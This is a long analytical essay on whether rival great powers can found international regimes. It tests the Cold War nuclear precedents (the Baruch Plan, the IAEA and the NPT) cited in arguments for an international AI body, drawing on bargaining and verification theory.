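# Founding international regimes during great-power rivalry: the precedents, and whether timing matters

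## The argument from the Cold War, and what it claims

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose statute took effect in 1957, promotes civil nuclear energy and inspects states to check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened for signature the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept the agency's inspections. The agency and the treaty, together with export controls and some related agreements, make up the non-proliferation regime. The United States and the Soviet Union backed the agency and the treaty in the middle of the Cold War, while each was building an arsenal to use against the other.

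Advocates of an international body for artificial intelligence (AI) cite this history to answer the objection that the United States and China are competing for the lead in AI and neither will accept limits while the other might pull ahead. President Trump raised a version of this objection at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. According to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, he said that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead, and he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. The advocates reply that American and Soviet leaders were also rivals but still built a nuclear regime.

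### Who makes the argument

The best-known version of the argument comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. At a US Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Durbin asked how an international authority could regulate AI developers outside the United States. Altman conceded that the idea sounds naive but said, "There is precedent. We've done it before with the IAEA" (*Senate Hearing 118-037*).

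His argument rested on American leverage and had little to do with Soviet-American diplomacy. He pointed to the chip supply chain, the limited number of competitive processors and American power over the companies, and inferred that Washington could set standards that other countries would need to join. Moments earlier, Durbin had set aside the nuclear example on the grounds that government had taken part in nuclear research "from day one" and AI was a different kind of innovation.

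Altman's emphasis on cooperation between rivals came later, and did not develop steadily. His next Senate appearance, in May 2025, was about how to beat China, and Fortune (2025) reported him stressing that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI down. In February 2026 he told an audience in New Delhi that the world may need "something like the IAEA", as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* records. In July he again named the agency as a model, and SiliconANGLE (2026) summarized his point as that rival powers have found ways to govern dangerous technologies together. He told the UN Security Council much the same on 23 September 2026, the day after Trump's speech, saying that countries that compete and dislike each other have sometimes worked together when faced with a powerful new technology.

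Others argue that the time to act is limited. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the world had responded to earlier dangerous technologies, "from nuclear arms control to aviation safety", by agreeing rules and building institutions. He then said, according to the UN transcript, that the window of opportunity to shape AI was closing. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, went further in an essay of July 2026. He wrote that in 1953 the concentration of nuclear capability in two rival powers seemed to make any arrangement impossible, but both sides then concluded that they would rather be able to see each other's activities than keep them hidden. The years from 1953 to 1957, he wrote, set the framework for the next seventy.

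These statements combine two claims that need different evidence. The first is that rival powers can found a regime. A single genuine case is enough to establish this, but it doesn't show how often rivals succeed or what they have to leave out in order to agree. The second is that founding should come early. This claim compares acting now with acting later, so the existence of the IAEA alone cannot support it. Showing whether waiting does any harm requires cases of late founding and of early attempts that failed.

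An international regime is the set of rules, procedures and organisations through which states govern one matter, whether or not a single treaty covers them all. The standard definition, from the political scientist Stephen Krasner's *Structural causes and regime consequences* (1982), is "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actor expectations converge" in a given area. In the nuclear case, a principle would be the belief that more nuclear-armed states make nuclear war more likely. The corresponding norm is that states without the bomb should not seek it. A rule is that they must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, and a procedure is a vote of the agency's board.

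Great-power rivalry is a lasting contest between the strongest states in which each treats the others' gains as a threat. Such rivals may refuse a rule that would make them both safer because one expects the other to gain more from it. Scholars disagree about how much regimes can matter amid such rivalry. Krasner writes that conventional structural thinkers, who explain world politics by the distribution of power, dismiss regimes as ineffectual at best. Writers in the tradition of the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius see them as an integral part of the international system, and a middle camp thinks they matter only under certain constrained conditions. If the conventional structural view is right, the Cold War precedent is worth very little, since rivals could found an agency because it would never bind them. So it matters how strong each regime was when it was founded, as well as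 whether the rivals signed.

### What bombs are made of

The nuclear cases depend on a few facts about uranium and plutonium. A fission bomb needs a material whose atoms split when neutrons hit them and release more neutrons, which split more atoms. Natural uranium cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction because only about 7 in every 1,000 of its atoms are uranium-235, the variety that can. Nearly all the rest are the slightly heavier uranium-238. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235 by separating the atoms by weight, for example by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while bomb designers want about 90 per cent. To enrich 1,000 atoms of natural uranium to 4 per cent while keeping all 7 atoms of uranium-235, a plant must remove about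 825 of the others. Reaching 90 per cent requires removing only about 167 more. A state that can make its own reactor fuel has therefore mastered most of the separation needed for bomb material.

Reactors provide a second route to weapons material. While a reactor runs, some of the uranium-238 in its fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, it can be separated chemically from the used fuel, a step known as reprocessing. The Hiroshima bomb used enriched uranium and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. A weapon requires a few kilograms of plutonium or a few tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Civil nuclear power brings a state part of the way to a bomb, but the state still needs one of these two materials, and both are produced in large installations that inspectors can visit. Safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting, monitoring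 and inspection, depend on that bottleneck. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which treat the supply of advanced chips as a similar bottleneck.

### The dates, and three meanings of "early"

In the loose version of the story, the superpowers saw the danger and promptly founded an agency to contain it. The dates show otherwise.

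| Date | Event | States that had tested a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 1945 | The United States tests an atomic bomb in New Mexico, then bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 1 |
| June 1946 | The United States presents the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy | 1 |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb | 2 |
| October 1952 | Britain tests its first bomb | 3 |
| December 1953 | President Eisenhower proposes an international atomic agency | 3 |
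| July 1957 | The IAEA's statute enters into force | 3 |
| February 1960 | France tests its first bomb | 4 |
| October 1964 | China tests its first bomb | 5 |
| July 1968 | The NPT opens for signature | 5 |
| March 1970 | The NPT enters into force | 5 |

The IAEA was founded in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, when three states had the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed eleven years later, when five did. The rivals agreed on the IAEA only after a much more ambitious proposal, the Baruch Plan, had failed. That plan would have handed all dangerous nuclear activities to an international organisation.

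These dates weaken Accascina's account most. Britain had already ended the concentration of nuclear weapons in two powers when Eisenhower spoke. The inspections that Accascina admires, inside the facilities of states that have signed the NPT, rest on a treaty of 1968, which is outside the window of 1953 to 1957. The NPT makes inspections compulsory for states without nuclear weapons, so Washington and Moscow were agreeing to have an agency watch third countries, not to "mutual visibility" between themselves. Rivals can accept that much more easily than inspectors in their own weapons plants, and AI advocates who want the leading American and Chinese laboratories open to inspection are asking for the harder concession.

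Whether 1957 counts as early depends on what "early" means. It can mean early in the rivalry, before the two sides are firmly hostile. In a paper on international security, OpenAI places AI at such a moment by calling the beginning years of the Cold War perhaps the closest historical parallel. In this sense the IAEA was late. The Berlin blockade and the Korean War were already over, and delegates approved the agency's statute in October 1956, the month of the Hungarian uprising. Looking back from 1991, one could place 1957 in the first quarter of the Cold War, but nobody in 1957 knew how long it would last. Nor does anyone today know how far along the American-Chinese rivalry is.

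"Early" can also mean early in the technology's development. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, and both superpowers had tested thermonuclear weapons by the mid-1950s, so the IAEA came very late as a response to the bomb. But it was early for civil nuclear power, the industry it was to inspect. Britain had opened its first large nuclear power station, Calder Hall, only in 1956, and the first full-scale American one, at Shippingport, started up in December 1957.

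The remaining sense of "early" concerns how far the capability has spread. Three states had nuclear weapons in 1957 and five had them in 1968, which is few compared with the number of industrial countries that could have built a bomb but had not yet done so. By this measure even the treaty looks early, although it came more than twenty years into the nuclear age. When Guterres warned the Council about a closing window, he did not specify which sense he meant, and the advice depends on it. A government worried about spread might still have years to act when it is already too late for one worried about a hardening rivalry.

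The two claims also conflict. The more bitter the rivalry was in 1957 and 1968, the more those dates support the claim that regimes can be founded despite rivalry, and the less they support the claim that founders must act before rivalry hardens. Hatz cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues that reverses the timing claim. In their view, the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an interest in stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. If so, 1946 was too early for that bargain.

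### A historian's warning

Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, objects to how both sides of the AI debate use this history. She teaches at the University of Vienna and has written a history of the IAEA. Röhrlich argues that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay, and that states settled it through long political, legal and technical negotiation. This is her answer to a common objection to the analogy, that nuclear technology has a hard line between the two uses and AI has none. Enrichment supports her point, since nothing physical in a centrifuge plant marks where making fuel ends and making weapons material begins.

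She is equally critical of the flattering version. Eisenhower presented his 1953 proposal as a way to share civil technology and prevent the spread of weapons. By her account, he also meant to make nuclear development legitimate despite its risks, draw public attention away from military uses of nuclear technology, and shape the emerging world order. Founding a regime is therefore partly a bid for leadership, and a rival will see it as one. States adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not the most foolproof available. According to Minval Politika's summary, a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* analysis similarly objects that the nuclear analogy credits the non-proliferation regime with successes that remain in dispute.

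The comparison can still be useful. Hatz found that much of the literature does not depend on AI and nuclear technology being alike. Some writers use the nuclear record to learn what will not work for AI, and others use it to get ambitious proposals considered at all. Altman's remark to Durbin is an example of the second use. It shows that an idea that sounds naive has been tried, but not that the design would transfer to AI.

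Röhrlich's most useful correction is to the view that Hiroshima convinced leaders they had to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which she thinks is too simple. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, cites scholars who hold that states needed a shared view of the danger before they could form the agency, and adds that the use of the bomb in 1945 had made the danger plain. AI has had no such event, which critics often count against the precedent. Röhrlich accepts this contrast, but notes that several leading figures of the early nuclear age believed they could not prevent the spread, and that the prospects of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to them as those of AI do to governments now. The twelve years between the bombings and the agency's founding support her view. If the bombings had been enough to produce a regime, the Baruch Plan, which came sooner after them, would have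 had a better chance than Eisenhower's agency.

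## Why the moment of founding could matter

The Baruch Plan failed while one state had the bomb, and Eisenhower's agency succeeded once three had it. Waiting may have helped the founders, or it may have lost them a great deal, because the later agency was so much weaker. Choosing between these readings requires an account of what changes while states wait. Political scientists have offered several, and they disagree about whether waiting helps the founders.

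### When nobody knows who will gain

Young (1989), in *The politics of international regime formation*, asked why states succeed in building regimes for some cross-border problems but fail for similar ones. Part of his answer is the "veil of uncertainty", an idea he drew from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. It is related to John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Governments know which state they represent, but if the rules will last for decades, they may be unable to tell whether those rules will help or hurt them. That uncertainty gives them reason to prefer fair terms and little reason to fight over details.

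If Young is right, rivals should agree most easily early in a technology's development, before anyone can see who will lead, and on general rules whose effects are hard to forecast. They should struggle to agree when one of them already has a lead that the rules would freeze or take away. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is among the clearest examples of this second situation.

Agreements made under a veil may not last, however. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models a pact that favours one party, when neither knows in advance which one and either can leave at any time. The parties join if each is optimistic enough that it is the favoured one, and a party leaves when experience convinces it that it is not. Vague terms slow this learning and prolong the pact, while precedents can end it sooner by making the future winner too obvious. The paper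 was written with trade bodies such as the World Trade Organization in mind, and its result is mathematical and does not draw on arms treaties. Still, it gives a reason to follow each case past the signing, to the point where the parties found out who had done well.

### Why lasting rules are harder to agree

The veil of uncertainty is thickest when rules are durable, because the distant future is hardest to forecast. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) comes close to the opposite conclusion about durable rules. He divides cooperation into two stages: states first bargain over which of several possible agreements to adopt, and then each has to keep the agreement despite the short-term gains from cheating.

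Earlier theorists concentrated on cheating, which they treated as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both cheat than if both comply. When the same players meet repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can deter cheating if they care enough about later rounds. On this view, a long "shadow of the future" favours cooperation.

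Fearon agrees, but points out that a long future also raises the stakes of the bargaining. Suppose that two deals are possible, one worth *x* a year to the first state and the other worth only *y*, and that the second state prefers the other one. Each holds out, paying the cost of having no agreement, until one gives in. The winner then enjoys its advantage every year. If it discounts the future at a rate *d*, the prize is worth (*x* − *y*)/*d*. An advantage of 1 a year is worth 10 at a discount rate of 10 per cent and 20 at 5 per cent, so patient states have more to fight for. Where delay occurs at all, the average wait in Fearon's model is

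(*x* − *y*) / *d*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two states' yearly costs of going without a deal. He gives an example with *x* = 1, *y* = 0, costs of 5 each and a discount rate of 10 per cent. In the slowest outcome that the model allows, the states then have a 63 per cent chance of agreeing within a year, and the average wait is one year. Halving the discount rate doubles the wait and cuts the chance of agreement in the first year to 39 per cent. At 1 per cent the average wait is ten years.

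In the cases, states should have more trouble founding a regime the stronger and more lasting they expect it to be, and they should found weak or temporary bodies quickly. A real deadline should also help. Fearon's example is the Kennedy Round of tariff talks, where the decisive concessions came only in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. A closing window (a limited period in which the states that matter would accept an agreement they would refuse before or after) can therefore speed up a deal, as long as both sides believe it is closing.

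The model allows only two deals. Fearon concedes that if many compromises are possible, bargaining theory gives no clear answer about delay. He adds that in talks among many states, a state that holds out risks being excluded, which shortens the standoff. That pressure is much weaker on a state whose absence would make the agreement pointless, as is usually true of both great powers in arms control.

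Uncertainty also has a different effect in Fearon's account than in Young's. In one version of Fearon's model, each state knows how much it loses by going without a deal but not how much its rival loses, and each delays to prove that it can hold out. More uncertainty about the rival means longer standoffs. The two accounts are compatible, because Young's veil is uncertainty about a state's own future and Fearon's uncertainty is about the rival's staying power. But leaders in a rivalry often feel sure of their own future, and Young's veil then doesn't apply to them, even if the technology is new. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State, wrote that the "Soviet Bloc economy cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output", and that Washington should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Trump's talk of the American lead in AI expresses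 the same confidence.

Fearon also warns against drawing conclusions from serious negotiations alone. States that expect cheating to wreck any agreement stay away or sign something vague rather than bargain seriously, so serious negotiations mostly concern problems where enforcement looked manageable. Anyone who studies only those negotiations will overestimate how easily rivals can found a regime.

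### Vested interests and the spread of a capability

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) contains the best-known statement of the timing problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, a society can still change its course easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what to change. By the time the harms are clear, firms, users and governments have built so much around the technology that controlling it is slow and expensive. People who want to act early tend to cite the difficulty of late control and forget how little is known at the start. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct.

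In the 1920s, for example, the powers could not agree on limits for land forces or aircraft, partly because civilian vehicles and aircraft factories could so easily be converted to military use. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, observe that governments could instead have banned the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, and might then have spotted violations without inspectors. But the civilian economy would have lost all the benefits of motor transport. In 1895 it would have lost almost nothing from a ban, though hardly anyone would have understood the ban's purpose. The problem is general, since Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications, and states do not want to give up the civilian ones.

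Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, argues for acting early in the third sense, before a capability has spread. Writing about lethal autonomous weapons, he says that keeping a capability from spreading may be much easier than destroying it, or the know-how behind it, afterwards. So he sees a possible window for coordinated action. But he also reports that after eight years of discussing these weapons under the UN convention on conventional weapons, governments barely managed in December 2021 to agree on ten more days of talks. He argues this is because arms control generally does not happen when it limits the power of powerful states, and some of them expect these weapons to become very useful.

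Together these arguments imply that pre-emptive bans, which are agreed before anyone has deployed the weapon, will succeed when nobody has invested much in the weapon and no great power expects a large advantage from it. If both conditions have to hold, the early bans that are easy to agree will mostly cover weapons that the great powers did not want very much.

Even a weak early institution may be worth having because of lock-in, the tendency of early rules and institutions to persist as changing them becomes harder. Fearon describes several ways in which an existing regime makes later bargains easier. Earlier rounds leave precedents on which negotiators can converge, and the regime's procedures settle who may propose what and when. A breakdown also does more political damage once it threatens an institution with a name and a history. If regimes grow this way, the later strengthening in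 each case should have built on the founding text and used the founding body. Lock-in can also preserve mistakes. Trager mentions critics who argue that the nuclear regime's promise to share peaceful technology led some states to develop weapons they otherwise would not have.

### Shocks, and the risk of settling too soon

One reason to wait is that a disaster can create a demand for rules that argument had failed to create. Young's study of regime formation covers such shocks. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and states adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents that September. They acted quickly because an institution was ready to respond. Lawyers had done preparatory work before the accident, and Young gives some of the credit to Hans Blix, who headed an agency that was by then 29 years old.

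Young adds that shocks may affect existing regimes differently from new ones. When the number of northern fur seals fell sharply in the 1980s, the United States refused to ratify a protocol extending the treaty that protected them, and many observers attributed the refusal to the decline. American animal-rights advocates had concluded that the regime was inadequate. Nobody can schedule a shock, and a government that waits for one before founding a regime will suffer the harm first.

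A more calculating reason to wait is that a weak early pact may prevent a better one. Once leaders have signed something, the public may relax and the negotiators may move on to other work. This is hard to test, because the better pact never existed. By July 1963, American and Soviet negotiators had spent six years on a ban on all nuclear tests, and could not agree on how many on-site inspections Moscow would allow. They settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory but still allowed underground tests. President Kennedy saw it as "half a loaf", according to Fearon, and a comprehensive ban did not open for signature until 1996. Perhaps the smaller treaty removed the public pressure that would have produced the larger one sooner. But it did not prevent the larger treaty if the dispute over inspections had already ruled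 that treaty out.

### Inspection without exposure

Coe and Vaynman try to explain the general problem behind that dispute over inspections. Arming is expensive, so two rivals would both be better off if they could reach the same balance of power by agreement at lower cost. A state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere, so fear of cheating does not fully explain why rivals seldom reach such agreements. Coe and Vaynman argue that the obstacle is that inspectors see more than they came to check. Nikita Khrushchev made this point to the American diplomat Averell Harriman by saying that nobody could stop a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese from going for it.

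In their model one state may arm in secret and the other watches it. Under a deal, the watching state makes concessions in return for restraint and withdraws them if it discovers cheating. Leaving out the discounting of future periods, the first state will refrain from secret arming if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and *τ* is the chance that the other side catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the most that the other side can offer for restraint, *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than if caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of the effort. With the illustrative values *S* = 10, *G* = 30 and *k* = 1, an 11 per cent chance of detection is enough if *λ* is 0.1. If the state can arm faster and *λ* is 0.3, the chance of detection has to be at least 71 per cent.

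Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If spies and satellites can meet it, the rivals don't need inspectors. Otherwise the first state has to open itself up, and a maximum also applies, which they call the security requirement. The first state must not reveal so much about its defences that the watching state would do better to attack or out-arm it than to keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

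Both limits change over time, and in more than one direction. As a state becomes more proficient in a technology, *λ* rises and the state needs closer monitoring, which favours agreement while the technology is new. Better sensors favour waiting, and so does the accumulation of weapons. A state allowed a hundred nuclear weapons gains less by hiding a few extra than a state allowed none, so a cap late in an arms race requires less intrusive monitoring than an early ban.

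The evidence comes from three settings. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their largest warships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it on the slipway. They reached no such agreement on armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors to monitor. Britain feared that inspections would reveal what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and so show how little its guarantee to defend France was worth.

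Cold War negotiations over a freeze on strategic weapons failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made missile silos visible. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required inspectors because the missiles sat on mobile launchers that could evade satellites. The Americans at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms themselves. The final version gave access to a single production site, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

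The remaining case is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the security office that protected him, while the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the danger to the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. That seems too strong, since they also report that Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, and permanent inspections would have prevented this.

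The 1987 treaty can also be read another way. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, between the failed round of talks and the successful one, and the new leadership decided that the Soviet military objected to inspectors more to hide incompetence than to protect secrets. On this reading, a political change preceded the technical solution, or at least made it acceptable.

Fearon disagrees with Coe and Vaynman about the main obstacle. He grants that the superpowers could not monitor each other well in the 1950s, but thinks the larger obstacle was that Dulles expected the United States to outlast the Soviet Union and get better terms. Coe and Vaynman reply to this kind of argument that even a believer in American superiority should want that superiority at the lowest cost, so the belief alone cannot rule out a deal. If they are right, founders should wait for better sensors or invent them. If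 Fearon is right, founders have to wait until one side stops believing it will win by holding out, and better sensors won't hasten that. The Dulles memorandum fits Fearon's account well, and the contrast between 1964 and 1972 fits Coe and Vaynman's, but neither piece of evidence excludes the other obstacle.

Coe and Vaynman also suggest that a neutral inspectorate could ease the problem by reporting only whether a state complies. Both sides would have to trust the inspectorate, and that trust takes time to earn, which is a reason to create it before anyone needs it badly.

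### What rivals must believe

Robert Jervis approached timing through the beliefs of leaders. In *Security Regimes* (1982), he argued that great powers can build a security regime only if they prefer a regulated environment to one in which each looks after itself, and if each believes that the others share this preference. None can believe that expansion is the best route to safety, and all must regard war and the pursuit of security on their own as costly. His best example is the Concert of Europe, the system of consultation that the powers set up after defeating Napoleon. He doubted that Soviet-American relations qualified, because narrow self-interest could explain most of both sides' restraint.

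Jervis's conditions are more likely to hold after an exhausting war or a serious scare than at the start of a rivalry, when each side still hopes to win. If he is right, the agreements in these cases should have come late in the rivalry or during a thaw, however old the technology was. That is hard to reconcile with the advice to found a regime before rivalry hardens. The attitudes that make early rivals less hostile may also make them less afraid, and so less ready to agree.

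A new leader can abruptly change the beliefs that guide a government. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) traces some arms control between adversaries to uncertainty about domestic politics, such as during a leadership transition or social unrest. These opportunities arise irregularly and nobody can plan for their timing far ahead, so a government that wants to use one needs to have a draft agreement ready.

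### Founding with an expiry date

States that do not know how an agreement will affect them can also sign it for a limited time. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, models parties who are unsure how an agreement will distribute the gains but learn from experience. The more uncertain they are, the more likely they are to limit the agreement's duration and provide for renegotiation. They are less likely to do so when there is more noise, her term for variation in results that the agreement did not cause, because they then learn little from experience and a review is worth less to them. Her main case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose drafters gave it an initial term of 25 years.

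An expiry date also addresses the problem Fearon raises, since his model implies that states settle faster when they would have less time to enjoy better terms. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a permanent advantage of 1 a year is worth 20, but one that lapses after five years is worth only about 4.4, so the parties have much less reason to hold out. Renewal is uncertain, however, because by then the losers know who they are, and the model of Bowen and colleagues suggests that they may leave. A short term therefore makes a regime easier to found but harder to keep. The cases should show whether states renewed on the old terms, improved them or walked away.

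### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose that an attempt to found a regime now succeeds with probability *p*. Success yields a pact worth *a* at birth, plus later growth *g*. If the attempt fails, states can try again later and succeed with probability *r*. If they wait from the start, they succeed with probability *q*. A regime founded later is worth *b*, which is more than *a* because its founders understand the danger and the means of verification better. Delay costs *h*, whether it follows a failure or a decision to wait. Trying now is the better choice if

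*p*(*a* + *g*) + (1 − *p*)(*rb* − *h*) > *qb* − *h*

The figures below are invented. They start from *p* = 0.3, *a* = 2, *r* = 0.4, *q* = 0.5, *b* = 8 and *h* = 1.

| Assumption | Value of trying now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The early pact grows (*g* = 3) | 3.04 | 3.00 |
| The early pact never grows (*g* = 0) | 2.14 | 3.00 |
| It grows, but failure does more damage (*g* = 3, *r* = 0.3) | 2.48 | 3.00 |
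| It never grows, but failure does no damage (*g* = 0, *r* = 0.5) | 2.70 | 3.00 |
| It grows, and delay costs more (*g* = 3, *h* = 2) | 2.34 | 2.00 |

With these numbers, the decision depends mostly on growth. A pact worth 2 that has an even chance of becoming one worth 8 has an expected growth of 3, which is just enough to justify the attempt. The fourth row illustrates the crowding-out argument. Even if failure doesn't affect the later odds, trying now is worse, because success would leave the states with a pact worth 2 instead of a chance worth 3. Lowering *r* from 0.4 to 0.39 is enough to reverse the result in the first row. Nobody could estimate such a probability to within a hundredth, so a government could not use the example to decide what to do. But the example does show that it would be useful to know how often weak regimes grew in the past and whether failed attempts made later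 ones less likely to succeed.

The formula treats founding as one actor's choice, although the chance of success depends on what each rival expects of the other. A state that is visibly eager to sign gives its rival a reason to hold out. The formula also uses the same values for every state, though the leading state may lose from a pact that benefits the rest, and it allows only one further attempt. In the table, a failure never improves the later odds, but in practice each side can learn from a failed negotiation what the other will never accept. If that raised *r* to 0.6, trying now would be worth 3.26 even with a pact that never grew.

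## The Baruch Plan, 1945–1949

In June 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. It had tested its first bomb eleven months earlier, and no other state would test one for another three years. No later negotiation over nuclear weapons came so early in their spread, so this is the obvious test of the advice to act before a capability spreads. The plan, named after Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it, would have created a much stronger body than any that states later accepted, but it had failed by the end of the year.

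### From Bohr's appeals to a UN commission

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised the problem of controlling atomic weapons before anyone had built one. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on control. In his memorandum for Roosevelt, he warned of an arms race and asked for a full exchange of scientific information, with some guarantee of common security. But he did not explain how control would work, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. He proposed nothing specific on verification, the order of steps, or what would happen to existing plants and weapons. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly saw him as a possible security risk.

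Officials came to the idea differently. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had taken a hard line with Moscow, but changed his mind late in 1945 when he found that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. In December he took to Moscow a scheme adapted from one by Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research. States would first share basic science and then admit UN inspectors. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission to study the matter, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946. This was easy to agree on because a study obliged neither side to give up anything. The order of the steps was already contentious. Byrnes upset President Truman by leaving key passages about it out of the text he presented in Moscow, and later had to put them back.

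### What the authority would have owned

Washington now needed a policy to bring to the Commission. Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and the committee gave most of the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its best-known member. Their report of March 1946, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, is the most detailed American plan of the period.

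The consultants first studied inspection and unanimously decided that it would not be enough on its own. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) argued that civil and military work share most of the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge a state's intentions. They cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant in national hands would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. Inspectors would also need to track where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants added that few good engineers would want the job, and that inspectors would not know how to look for a type of factory they had never heard of.

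So the consultants proposed to take the dangerous work away from states altogether and give it to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations.

| Activity | Who would carry it out | How the authority would control it |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | The authority | Ownership or leases, and repeated geological surveys |
| Enriching uranium and making plutonium | The authority | Ownership of the plants, which it would spread among countries |
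| Research on atomic explosives | The authority | A monopoly on the work |
| Small research reactors and reactors for medical or industrial isotopes | States and private bodies | Licences, leased fuel and occasional visits |
| Power reactors | States and private bodies | Review of designs, leased fuel and frequent visits |

Ownership would have made inspection much simpler. If only the authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, and inspectors would have to find it but not prove what the ore was for. The consultants thought that if the authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the state for access.

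The Acheson–Lilienthal Report also considered what would happen if the regime collapsed. The international authority would have no army capable of defending its plants, so the report proposed a "strategic balance" in which each major country had some of the plants and stockpiles on its soil. If one government seized those within its reach, the others could do the same. This was meant to protect against a sudden nuclear monopoly by keeping several states about equally close to a bomb.

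One weak technical assumption was that nuclear fuel could be "denatured" by adding an isotope (another variety of the same element) that would spoil it for weapons but leave it usable in reactors. The authority would lease states only this denatured fuel. The consultants admitted that a skilled state could remove the added isotope with great effort. According to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), questions from the public led General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, to convene a group of its scientists on denaturing less than two weeks after publication. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that this kind of denaturing has never worked in practice.

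The consultants had much less to say about how to move from an American monopoly to an international one. Control of raw materials had to come first, and the United States would release its secrets in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the earliest disclosures might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year effort by up to a year. Neither group set a date for the United States to stop making bombs. The consultants reassured readers that the American plants would stay on American soil throughout the transition, so the country would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down. The negotiations that followed were largely about the schedule, which the consultants had left to diplomats because they thought it would affect whether other states accepted the plan but not whether the plan would work.

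### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

Truman chose Baruch as his delegate to the Commission largely because Congress and conservative opinion would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for Acheson and Lilienthal, and rewrote their plan. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the making of the bomb, points out that the consultants had deliberately avoided punishment and the veto. Baruch made both central to his plan, and on 14 June 1946 he called for swift and certain punishment of violators, which could extend to atomic attack and which no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto.

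His other changes drew less attention. He wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. He also returned mining and refining to private industry, subject to the authority's licences and inspection. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would guarantee the elimination of its stockpile only once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb.

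Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported a warm reception in the chamber but complaints in the corridors that the veto clause was unrealistic. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the clause useless, because the only serious sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and a Security Council veto could not stop the other powers from fighting one. But Baruch had told the American public that the clause was essential, which left him little room to trade it away.

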